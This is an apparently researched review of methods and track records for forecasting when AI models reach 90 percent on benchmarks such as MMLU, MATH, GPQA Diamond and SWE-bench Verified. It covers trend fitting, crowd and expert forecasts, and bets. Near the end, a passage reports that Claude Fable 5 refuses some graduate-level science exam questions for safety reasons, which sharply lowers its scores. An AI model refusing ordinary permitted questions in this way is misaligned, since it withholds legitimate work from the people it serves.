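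A forecaster also needs to notice when the trend changes. The researchers simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, and their method usually detected it within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time.

### From an ability trend to a date

The ECI uses the same formula on a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. A score of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1, so the ability a model needs is:

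C = D + ln(9) / α = D + 2.20 / α

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a difficulty of 145.4 for both ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. The table starts from GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, and uses an assumed growth rate of 14 points a year.

| | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| ECI needed for 50 percent | 145.4 | 145.4 |
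| ECI needed for 90 percent | 155.9 | 172.9 |
| Points above GPT-5 | 5.9 | 22.9 |
| Time needed at 14 points a year | 5 months | 20 months |
| Forecast date of 90 percent | January 2026 | March 2027 |

The same model would reach 50 percent on both benchmarks, but the dates for 90 percent are more than a year apart. The date when models will reach 50 percent on a benchmark is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to when they will reach 90 percent.

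The forecast dates depend just as much on the growth rate. At 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning, the dates would be July 2026 and May 2029.

The ability part of the example can be compared with what happened. In Epoch AI's data, the first model to score above 155.9 points was GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.2 in February 2026, a month after the date in the table. This isn't an independent check, because Epoch AI used the same models to estimate the rate of 14 points a year.

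A slope rounded to 0.08 could be anything from 0.075 to 0.085, which moves the WeirdML date by about three months. The ability estimates are uncertain too. Claude Fable 5's is 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8, or nearly three months of progress either way.

For MMLU, the formula must also include the guessing floor of 25 percent and a ceiling, here 96 percent. The required ratio of points above the floor to points below the ceiling is (90 − 25) / (96 − 90) = 10.8, so ln(10.8) = 2.38 replaces 2.20. This change is small, but a ceiling of 92 percent would raise the value to 3.48.

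### Whether one number is enough

Forecasting with a single ability score means assuming that a model which is better at mathematics is also better at everything else. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly true. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general ability predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

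The model that holds a benchmark record is often especially strong at that kind of task without having the highest general ability. Claude Opus 4.5 set the 2025 record on SWE-bench Verified with an ECI of 150.0, while Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, had an ECI of 153.1. A forecaster who converts the highest ECI into a benchmark score may therefore miss a record set by a model with less general ability but more skill at coding.

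*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that the largest single factor explained 74.5 percent of the variation that benchmark scores shared. Adjusting for release date lowered this by 14.9 percentage points, so part of what looks like general ability is that newer models are better at most things.

Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. Several factors predicted the scores better than one index with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The case for adding factors is therefore fairly weak, at least for prediction. Using more factors also requires more data, which is scarce for leading models.

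Companies may also raise scores on the benchmarks they advertise without improving general ability. Ho and colleagues estimated models' abilities separately from benchmarks that leading companies report and from ones they don't. The estimates from reported benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, equal to about two and a half months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences as large.

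### Measuring ability after a benchmark fills up

All these methods need benchmarks that still distinguish between the best models. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer does. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) examines whether a model's transcript, the full record of how it solved a problem, still contains information about the model's ability when the problem is easy.

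The researchers used past models to recreate saturation. For each half-year, they took the previous half-year's models as references and treated the problems that the three best of these had all solved as a saturated benchmark. They used the remaining, harder problems to measure each new model's true ability, again with item response theory. The prediction methods received only transcripts of correct answers to the easy problems, so the scores themselves could not inform the predictions.

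The main test covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, using 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026. In the most successful method, an AI judge compared a new model's transcript with a reference model's and decided which showed more ability. The researchers then used the reference models' known abilities to turn these comparisons into an estimate of the new model's ability.

| Method | Mean squared error |
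|---|---|
| Assume the average ability of the reference models | 1.37 |
| Judge each transcript alone | 1.01 |
| Compare numerical summaries of the text (embeddings) | 1.01 |
| Use simple features, such as length | 0.86 |
| Compare transcripts in pairs | 0.26 |

Comparing pairs reduced the squared error by a factor of 5.3, and the typical error, which is its square root, by a factor of 2.3. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than the average older one. Extending the trend in ability would probably beat it too.

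Hiding the model's reasoning from the judge roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. This is a practical problem because companies often keep the reasoning of their leading models private. Even without the reasoning, the method beat the baseline in coding on all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Among the four subjects, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. In mathematics and science, where the researchers could also test earlier periods, the method failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods.

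Its worst failure came in early 2025, with the first reasoning models. In mathematics, the judge placed all of them far too low, with a squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for new models without reasoning. Hiding the reasoning text cut the error only to 3.37. The September 2024 forecast by Ho and colleagues was also too low for the same reason, though by much less.

### Forecasts from training compute

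Companies have long wanted to know how good a large model will be before they pay to train it. The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), OpenAI fitted a power law to the results of smaller models and predicted performance on HumanEval from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Under a power law, multiplying the compute by a given factor always changes the result by the same proportion.

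OpenAI predicted the mean log pass rate, which is the logarithm of the model's chance of solving a problem, averaged over all the problems. Logarithms make early progress visible, because a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100 percent. But two models with the same mean log pass rate can have different ordinary scores, known as pass@1. For example, a model that solves two problems with chances of 90 and 10 percent has the same mean log pass rate as one that solves each with a chance of 30 percent, but their pass@1 scores are 50 and 30 percent. OpenAI also noted that results on single problems could get worse with scale even while the average improved smoothly.

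Meta forecast Llama 3's benchmark accuracy in two steps. It first used compute to predict the probability a model would assign to the right answer, then converted that probability into accuracy with an S-curve. Forecasting through general ability follows the same two steps, but predicts a measure of general ability in the first step instead of that probability.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues about why the second step is difficult for multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40 percent. It is marked right if the three wrong answers get 20 percent each, but wrong if one of them gets 45 percent. To predict accuracy, a forecaster must therefore also predict how the remaining probability divides among the wrong answers, and that division can change irregularly as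 models grow.

Training after the main run also makes forecasting harder, because it can raise scores substantially without changing the compute in the forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the highest score that models can reach with a given amount of compute, instead of the average. Lourie and colleagues found predictable trends on fewer than half of the tasks they examined, and they advise researchers to check that a trend exists for a task before relying on it. They also think better techniques might eventually solve the problem, much as training neural networks went from notoriously difficult to routine.

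Outsiders also lack the smaller runs that these methods start from, whereas anyone can look up release dates and published scores.

### Scores as a measure of task length

METR's measure of task length could also serve as the intermediate measure of general ability. Commenters on LessWrong have sketched a way to connect it to benchmark scores, but the commenter who tried it on SWE-bench Verified never published a full analysis.

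It assumes that the lengths of a benchmark's tasks are log-normally distributed, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model solves every task shorter than h and fails every longer one. Then:

score = Φ((ln h − μ) / s)

Here μ is the average of the log lengths, s is their spread, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If h doubles at regular intervals, ln h rises in a straight line, and the score follows Φ over time. This normal cumulative curve is S-shaped like the logistic curve but approaches 100 percent faster. The table shows the difference when both curves take 12 months to go from 50 to 90 percent.

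| Change in score (percent) | Logistic curve (months) | Normal cumulative curve (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 90 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 90 to 95 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 90 to 99 | 13.1 | 9.8 |

The choice of curve hardly matters for a 90 percent target, and forecasters could not tell from noisy scores which curve is right. The possible advantage is that the curve's shape comes from the tasks, so a forecaster who knows how long people take on each task could estimate s before any model has done well, and then use METR's trend to predict the scores.

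A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* worked in the opposite direction, from benchmark scores to task length. He estimated the lengths of SWE-bench Verified's tasks from the times at which programmers had saved their changes, and assumed that success declines with task length at the average rate in METR's data. On these assumptions, the rise from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8 percent to Mythos Preview's 93.9 percent corresponded to an increase in task length from 6 to 34.4 hours.

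Other commenters doubted the result. A 5.7-fold increase in 61 days means a doubling every 24 days, while METR's latest estimate of the doubling time was about four months. In the commenter's results, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time was only about three times the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, but a ratio of five or six is more common. Models may also have memorised some of the solutions.

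The commenter worried most about the ceiling. With the simple formula above and the same spread of lengths, lowering the ceiling from 100 to 95 percent would change the increase from 5.7-fold to about 24-fold.

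## Forecasts by crowds, experts and bettors

A curve fitted to past scores gives a date for reaching 90 percent, but people must judge how far to trust it. Since 2020, crowds, AI experts and people betting their own money have made that judgement about MMLU, APPS and similar benchmarks, and the dates for many of their forecasts have now passed.

In most of these exercises, each person assigns probabilities to a range of scores, such as a 50 percent chance that the best score will be below 80 and a 25 percent chance that it will be above 85. The organisers then merge these forecasts or take the median answer. This usually improves accuracy because individual errors partly cancel out, but it can't remove an error that everyone makes.

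### The misses of 2022

In August 2021, Steinhardt commissioned Hypermind, a crowd forecasting site, to produce forecasts on four benchmarks. The participants were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions. They predicted the best score any model would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

The first results were far above the forecasts. For June 2022, the crowd expected 57 percent on MMLU, but the best score was 67.5 percent. On MATH, it expected 12.7 percent, but the best score was 50.3 percent. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass even 20 percent on MATH.

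The size of the error on MATH depended on the timing of Google's Minerva paper, which came out at the very end of June. If Google had waited another week, the forecast would have been almost six points too high instead of almost 38 points too low, because the best earlier score was about 7 percent. The forecasters' mistake was to assign so little probability to a jump. The error on MMLU did not depend on a late release, since Gopher had already scored 60 percent in December 2021.

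Steinhardt knew the field far better than most forecasters, but he expected even slower progress on MATH than they did. Cotra and Piper found no advance predictions from other researchers to compare with his.

Hypermind's crowd did little better on MMLU the next year. In July 2022, its median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2 percent. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, far outside the crowd's range, while the MATH result of 69.6 percent was within the crowd's range for that benchmark.

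One participant blamed the site's design. He recalled that an earlier version had limited how wide a range people could enter, and he suspected that showing the current best score pulled uninformed forecasters' estimates down towards it.

### The same question on Metaculus

Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* copied the Hypermind question, including its rules on which scores count. In July 2022, the Metaculus crowd's forecast for June 2023 was slightly higher than Steinhardt's median of 82 percent. The Metaculus and Hypermind crowds had access to the same public information, but their forecasts were about ten points apart. The choice of crowd, and perhaps how the site collected answers, changed the forecast more than most choices between trend lines did.

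The Metaculus medians for later years were also close to the results. In 2022 the crowd expected 88 percent for 2024 and 93 percent for 2025. GPT-4o scored 88.7 percent in May 2024, and by mid-2025 the best reported scores were in the low nineties.

However, a small error in points can correspond to a large error in time. The score rose by only 2.3 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o, so a forecast that was two points off in this range could have been a year early or late. The benchmark's faulty questions also limited how far off a forecast could be above 93 percent.

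Medians from shortly before a question closes are weaker evidence. For one of the dates, the last Metaculus median was 86.6 percent and the result was 86.4 percent, the score OpenAI had published for GPT-4 in March 2023. By June, forecasters only had to guess whether anyone would beat that score within a few weeks.

### Superforecasters against AI experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants, allows a direct comparison between superforecasters and experts. Participants made forecasts, tried to persuade those who disagreed with them, and then revised their answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

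The table shows the probability, in percent, that each group gave to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2 | 25 |
| Best score on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1 | 43.5 |
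| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| **Average** | 9.7 | 24.6 |

The benchmark figures are probably the chances that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, the experts' 25 percent for MMLU is an ordinary miss, which good forecasters should make one time in four. A result to which the superforecasters gave a 7.2 percent chance should happen about one time in 14.

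The four results are not independent, because the same few models drove progress on all of them. Both groups mostly made a single mistake about the pace of progress, which affected all four forecasts. Treating the results as independent makes the forecasts look much worse together than they do individually. On that assumption, the superforecasters would have given all four results a joint chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts about 1 in 500.

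The superforecasters' early answers suggest that some of them were not following AI closely. In the first stage, they gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55 percent, though Minerva had reached 50.3 percent around the time they answered. In the second stage, when at least one participant cited the Hypermind results as a warning, they raised their forecasts substantially, but the new forecasts were still too low. By August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave roughly even odds that the 2024 MMLU score would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile.

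The experts' advantage did not extend to the tournament as a whole. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. On two questions about climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off:

- **Hydrogen made with renewable electricity** cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.
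- **Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air** captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

These were mostly different experts from those who answered the AI questions. Still, a tendency among specialists to expect fast progress in their own field could explain the forecasts on both subjects, and AI did progress fast. The AI experts may therefore have been more accurate partly because they were optimistic about technology in general, and not only because they understood language models better.

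Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their answers raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions favored these rules because they were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The result is still a reason to start from a trend line and to ask forecasters for a good argument before departing from it.

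### Questions that ask for a date

isinlor's 2020 question, on when AI would become competent across the subjects of MMLU, resolved as 20 June 2025. The last median, from 91 forecasters, was 18 August 2025, only two months later. An earlier snapshot from Metaculus has a median of 28 July 2025, with a quarter of the probability before November 2024 and a quarter after September 2026. If that range was up to date, the snapshot comes from 2024 or earlier, and the crowd was right to within about six weeks well in advance. Metaculus keeps old predictions unless people change them, though, so the early part of the range may simply have been stale.

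By June 2025, models had been averaging above 90 percent for some time. The question may have remained open because it required a minimum score in every subject. Its title refers to competency "across diverse fields of expertise", which would fit such a rule, and the older wording of the general AI question set a minimum of 75 percent per subject. One weak subject could then delay the resolution long after the average had passed 90 percent. Virology is an obvious candidate because its answer key contains many errors. The crowd's median date, which was still in the future, supports this explanation. Forecasters must have known about the high averages and would have been unlikely to keep a future date if an average had been enough.

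The APPS questions have been harder to settle. Metaculus opened its set of questions on the introductory problems in August 2022, with one for each year to 2025. Only six or seven people answered the first two. Going by the order of the questions, the results are for 2022 and 2023:

| Year | Middle half of the forecast (percent) | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6.5 to 19.5 | 11.9 | 7.08 |
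| 2023 | 32.9 to 54.6 | 42.5 | 54.5 |

The Metaculus forecast for 2022 was too high, perhaps because people expected a new result in the remaining four months. Its forecast for 2023 was too low, even though it implied a sixfold rise in the score. Neither result was very surprising, since both fell just inside the middle half of the forecast distribution.

At some later point, the running Metaculus forecast for the easiest part of APPS was 91.6 percent, presumably for 2024 or 2025. The set of questions closed to new predictions in September 2025 but had still not been resolved, and this one may never get a clear answer.

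The competition-level question has a threshold of 80 percent on the first attempt. With 140 forecasters, the median on Metaculus was 5 April 2027. In a snapshot from June 2025 or later, with 141 forecasters, the median had moved to 26 May 2027 and the lower quartile from July to September 2025. Forecasts usually drift later like this when time passes without news. Models were improving quickly on newer programming tests in the same period, but the forecast most likely drifted anyway because few developers still reported results on the competition problems in APPS. Forecasters therefore had to predict what people would publish as well as what models could do.

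Metaculus users have also been too early. The Metaculus estimate, based on 15 forecasters, was that AI would reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified on 7 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview passed that score in April, three months later.

### A date for four criteria at once

Far more people forecast on the general AI question than on any of these, and readers often quote its date as a forecast of overall AI progress. In early 2026 the median was about 2032 to 2033. Longterm Wiki's copy from 26 February gives a median of April 2033, from about 1,800 forecasters.

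This date reveals very little about the two benchmarks in the question. Suppose a forecaster gives the following chances that a system will meet each criterion by the end of 2028:

| Criterion | Chance (percent) |
|---|---|
| 90 percent on MMLU | 99 |
| 90 percent on the APPS interview problems | 80 |
| The two-hour Turing test | 70 |
| The model car | 50 |

The chance of meeting all four criteria can't be higher than 50 percent, the figure for the hardest one. It reaches 50 percent only if AI always meets the other three whenever a robot builds the car. If the four are independent, the chance is 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50, or about 28 percent. Requiring one system to do everything lowers it further. This forecaster's median for the whole question would therefore be later than 2028, even though the forecaster is almost certain about MMLU.

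A median of April 2033 for meeting all the criteria implies at least a 50 percent chance that AI meets each one by then. The implied median for 90 percent on MMLU is therefore April 2033 or earlier. AI actually reached that score many years before that date. If robots improved, the overall median would move earlier without any change in test scores.

### A bet on short timelines

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against a forum post that warned of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. In Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven events and bet that no more than one would happen by a given date. Three of the seven concerned benchmarks:

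- more than 80 percent on every one of the 57 MMLU subjects;
- more than 90 percent on MATH, without a calculator or the ability to run code;
- more than 80 percent top-1 strict accuracy on the competition problems in APPS.

The other four were a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a training run that used more than 10³⁰ operations or hardware worth $1 billion, a robot that could handle a load of dishes at roughly human speed, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

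Barnett and Besiroglu agreed to two bets. Tomás B. took the version ending on 1 January 2026 at even odds, $500 against $500. Nathan Helm-Burger took the version ending in 2030, risking $1,500 to win $500. His bet made sense only if he thought there was more than a 75 percent chance of at least two events happening. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25 percent chance of winning, and Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose. A bet therefore doesn't show which outcome the bettor thinks is more likely unless the odds are even.

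The bet's structure also favoured the other side more than it might seem. The general AI question needs every criterion, so the hardest one decides. Here any two of seven events were enough, so the second-easiest decided. If each event had an independent 25 percent chance, Barnett and Besiroglu would have won only about 44 percent of the time:

0.75⁷ + 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶ = 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.44

At even odds, they had the advantage only if each event had less than about a 23 percent chance of happening. Progress in AI tends to raise all the chances together, which changes these figures somewhat, but a bettor who judged each event "unlikely" could still easily lose.

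Barnett began to doubt the bet within months. After Minerva's result on MATH, he put his chances of winning at 50 percent for 2026 and 25 percent for 2030. In November 2022 he wrote that he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4, and paid. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023.

The two men settled the bet before two of the events had happened. Barnett said that he preferred to settle early and that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. He was almost certainly right to expect a loss, since reasoning models passed 90 percent on MATH in 2024 and AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, both before the first deadline.

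Most of the mistakes Barnett describes in his retrospective came from not looking closely at the tests. He had relied on descriptions of MATH as a collection of hard competition problems. When he downloaded it, he estimated that about 80 percent of the problems needed only routine calculation. He also learned that his starting point, a best score of 6.9 percent, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and old model. The score had been low partly because nobody had tried anything better.

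For MMLU, he had thought that random guessing scored 20 percent instead of 25, and he had not extended the trend, which pointed to 90 percent within a few years. For APPS, he had missed the AlphaCode finding that wrong programs could pass the tests. He would have lost under the rule about training costs if computing power had kept doubling every six months. Only the prediction about the robot still seemed sound to him.

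He may have judged himself too harshly on MMLU. The condition required more than 80 percent in every subject, but the trend he cited was for the average. In 2023, Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had met the condition, even with an average of 86.4 percent. The faulty answer key for virology makes the condition look even harder to meet, so the bet depended partly on errors that neither side had noticed.

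### Forecasts for 2025

In a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that most of them came from the site's newsletter and its followers on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

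The table compares the median forecast with the result on four of the benchmarks. The starting scores are the updated ones, which include OpenAI's o3. The last two columns show the forecast and actual growth in the odds of a correct answer.

| Benchmark | Start (percent) | Forecast | Result | Expected growth in the odds | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24 | 40 | 40.7 | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |
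| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 4.6 times | 8.2 times |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35 | 62 | 82 | 3.0 times | 8.5 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7 | 88 | 80.9 | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |

On a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, the median forecast of 1.1 was close to the result of 1.13. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for its tasks, so they had probably not considered whether such scores were possible.

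The large miss on Cybench came from a wrong prediction about what companies would publish. The rules required respondents to forecast the scores companies would report, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny.

For SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that reasoning models were well suited to coding and that companies worked hard to raise their scores on this benchmark. Both were true, but the forecast was still seven points too high. Epoch AI couldn't find a convincing explanation and thought the error might have been chance.

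People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Respondents overall did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

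AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026, but it can't compare the year-end forecasts with results until the year is over.

Another group of optimists also overshot on SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85 percent by the middle of that year, but the best score was 74.5 percent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. With data up to July 2026, they raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

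### Forecasts for 2026

Expert panels have made much less accurate forecasts for some of the same tests. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He joined a Forecasting Research Institute panel in August 2025, where experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

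Todd predicted 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel's. The best score was about 40 percent by the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, also well above the average forecast. Models reached 53 percent a year before that date.

Months before Todd joined the panel, 421 volunteers in the AI Digest survey forecast a FrontierMath score of 40 percent for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. The panel had more information but expected a lower score even a year after that date. Following the trend evidently helped forecasters more than professional standing did.

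Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent can be as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. On the log-odds scale, the two steps are nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.81.

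The largest forecasting error in Todd's review is in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

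### Too slow, or wrong in both directions?

Most of these benchmark forecasts were too low, but the pattern depends on the subject. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 resolved questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019 and checked where each result fell in the crowd's forecast. If a crowd has no bias, the results should be spread evenly, with as many above the median as below.

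Prieto found no bias across all 69 questions. But the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. He doubts that the last two measures have much to do with AI progress. The computing questions, for instance, were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

Surveys of AI researchers show a similar split. According to Planned Obsolescence, researchers in 2016 overestimated how fast AI would progress in games and robotics, and underestimated how fast it would progress in language and programming, the skills that MMLU and APPS measure.

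Some forecasts were too high even for language tests. Metaculus users expected a score of 80.6 on the hard questions in QuALITY by January 2025, but Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022) resolved at 69.7. The scoring subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer, so 69.7 corresponds to about 77 percent correct if the model answers every question. In the persuasion tournament, though, QuALITY scores came out higher than expected. The two questions used different measures, and the Metaculus result may be low because few developers still tested their best models on the hard questions.

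Forecasters also tend to be overconfident, whichever direction they lean. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked people for ranges that they were 90 percent confident would contain the answer. For a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right. Prieto found that the Metaculus crowd was overconfident too. When its forecast was too high, the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were well calibrated, results would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

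When forecasters give narrow ranges, every surprise looks like evidence of bias. The Hypermind crowd forecast 12.7 percent on MATH when the best score was 7 percent. That forecast would have been defensible if the crowd had also allowed a reasonable chance of a score of 40 or 50 percent. There are also fewer independent surprises than it seems, because one strong model can beat the forecasts on a dozen benchmarks in the same week.

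Even with these allowances, superforecasters and the general public probably do tend to underestimate progress. They underestimated scores in the 2022 tournament and again on the 2025 panel, despite having years to correct the mistake. For people who follow AI closely, the evidence is more mixed. The 2022 Metaculus crowd was nearly right about MMLU, and the AI Digest respondents were too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and about right on two. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that doesn't show how well these systems predict benchmark scores.

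The starting score may matter as much as who is forecasting. Forecasters underestimated progress most on benchmarks where models still scored below 50 percent: MATH (7 percent), OSWorld (24.5 percent) and Cybench (35 percent). They overestimated it most clearly on SWE-bench Verified, where the score was already 72 percent. Both errors would be expected if forecasters think in percentage points, because they would miss the acceleration at the bottom of the S-curve and then expect the rapid gains of the middle to continue near the top. A handful of benchmarks can't establish the pattern, but it suggests that forecasts of when models will reach 90 percent tend to be too late when a benchmark is new and too early when the score is already in the seventies.

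Forecasts that miss can still be off by only a few months. At the end of 2025, AI Digest's respondents, AI 2027 and the Metaculus crowd all looked too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Four months later, the best score had passed all their forecasts.

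## When models reached 90 percent

By late 2026, models had scored at least 90 percent on most of the benchmarks that forecasters ask about. The table shows when this first happened on eight of them. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written by specialists in many fields.

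| Benchmark | Released | First score (percent) | First at 90 percent | Model and score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9 (GPT-3) | December 2023 | Gemini Ultra, 90.0 | Google |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 72.6 (GPT-4o) | Uncertain | | |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8 (GPT-4) | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 91.9 | Google |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Under 10 (o1) | Not by August 2026 | | |
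| HumanEval | July 2021 | 28.8 (Codex) | May 2024 | GPT-4o, 90.2 | OpenAI |
| APPS, interview level | May 2021 | 0.7 (GPT-2) | No published score | | |
| LiveCodeBench | March 2024 | Not comparable | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 93.5 | DeepSeek |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2 (GPT-4o) | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 93.9 | Anthropic |

All the dates come from developers' own scores, and several would change under a stricter rule. For MMLU, Google had Gemini Ultra answer each question 32 times and combined the answers. Under the usual method, which gives the model five solved examples and takes a single answer, it scored 83.7 percent, less than GPT-4. Kaliaperumal lists 91.8 percent for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, but he includes only selected models, so another model may have passed 90 percent with a single answer earlier.

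The choice between those two dates also determines which of the 2022 trend lines for MMLU looks most accurate. The straight line reached 90 percent in November 2023, a month before Gemini Ultra. The S-curve from 0 to 100 percent reached it in October 2024, two months before o1.

Researchers passed 90 percent on HumanEval in 2023 by letting GPT-4 test and revise its own programs. GPT-4o later passed 90 percent in a single attempt on the original tests, but scored 87.4 percent on HumanEval+, which adds more tests to the same problems, according to Codesota's *Coding benchmarks*, a collection of published scores.

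For GPQA Diamond, Codesota's *Reasoning benchmarks* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 91.9 percent, or 182 of the 198 questions. With so few questions, sampling error alone gives a 95 percent interval of about 88 to 96 percent. But AI Stats, another collection of scores, lists higher results for later models, with 92.4 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 94.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. A score of 90 percent is far above the roughly 65 percent that doctoral-level specialists get in their own field.

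Collections like these need checking. AI Stats also lists a score of 92.8 percent for GPT-5 Pro, dated August 2025, which would mean models reached 90 percent three months earlier. But the site marks that entry as inferred from GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026.

Refusals can change a score more than sampling error does. Claude Fable 5 declines some science questions for safety reasons. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI measured 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions Fable 5 had refused. Counting the refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56 percent.

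On Humanity's Last Exam, the same model refused 9 percent of the questions, so without a substitute it could score at most 91 percent. The best models still score far below that. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gives Fable 5 the top score of 55.5 percent, again with Opus 4.8 as a substitute. AI Stats lists higher scores for models with tools, including 64.7 percent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 64.5 percent for Claude Mythos 5 in June.

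The date when models reached 90 percent is clearest for SWE-bench Verified. AI Tech Connect's *What the May 2026 board actually says* (2026) calls Mythos Preview's score the first above 90 percent. That score came six weeks after OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

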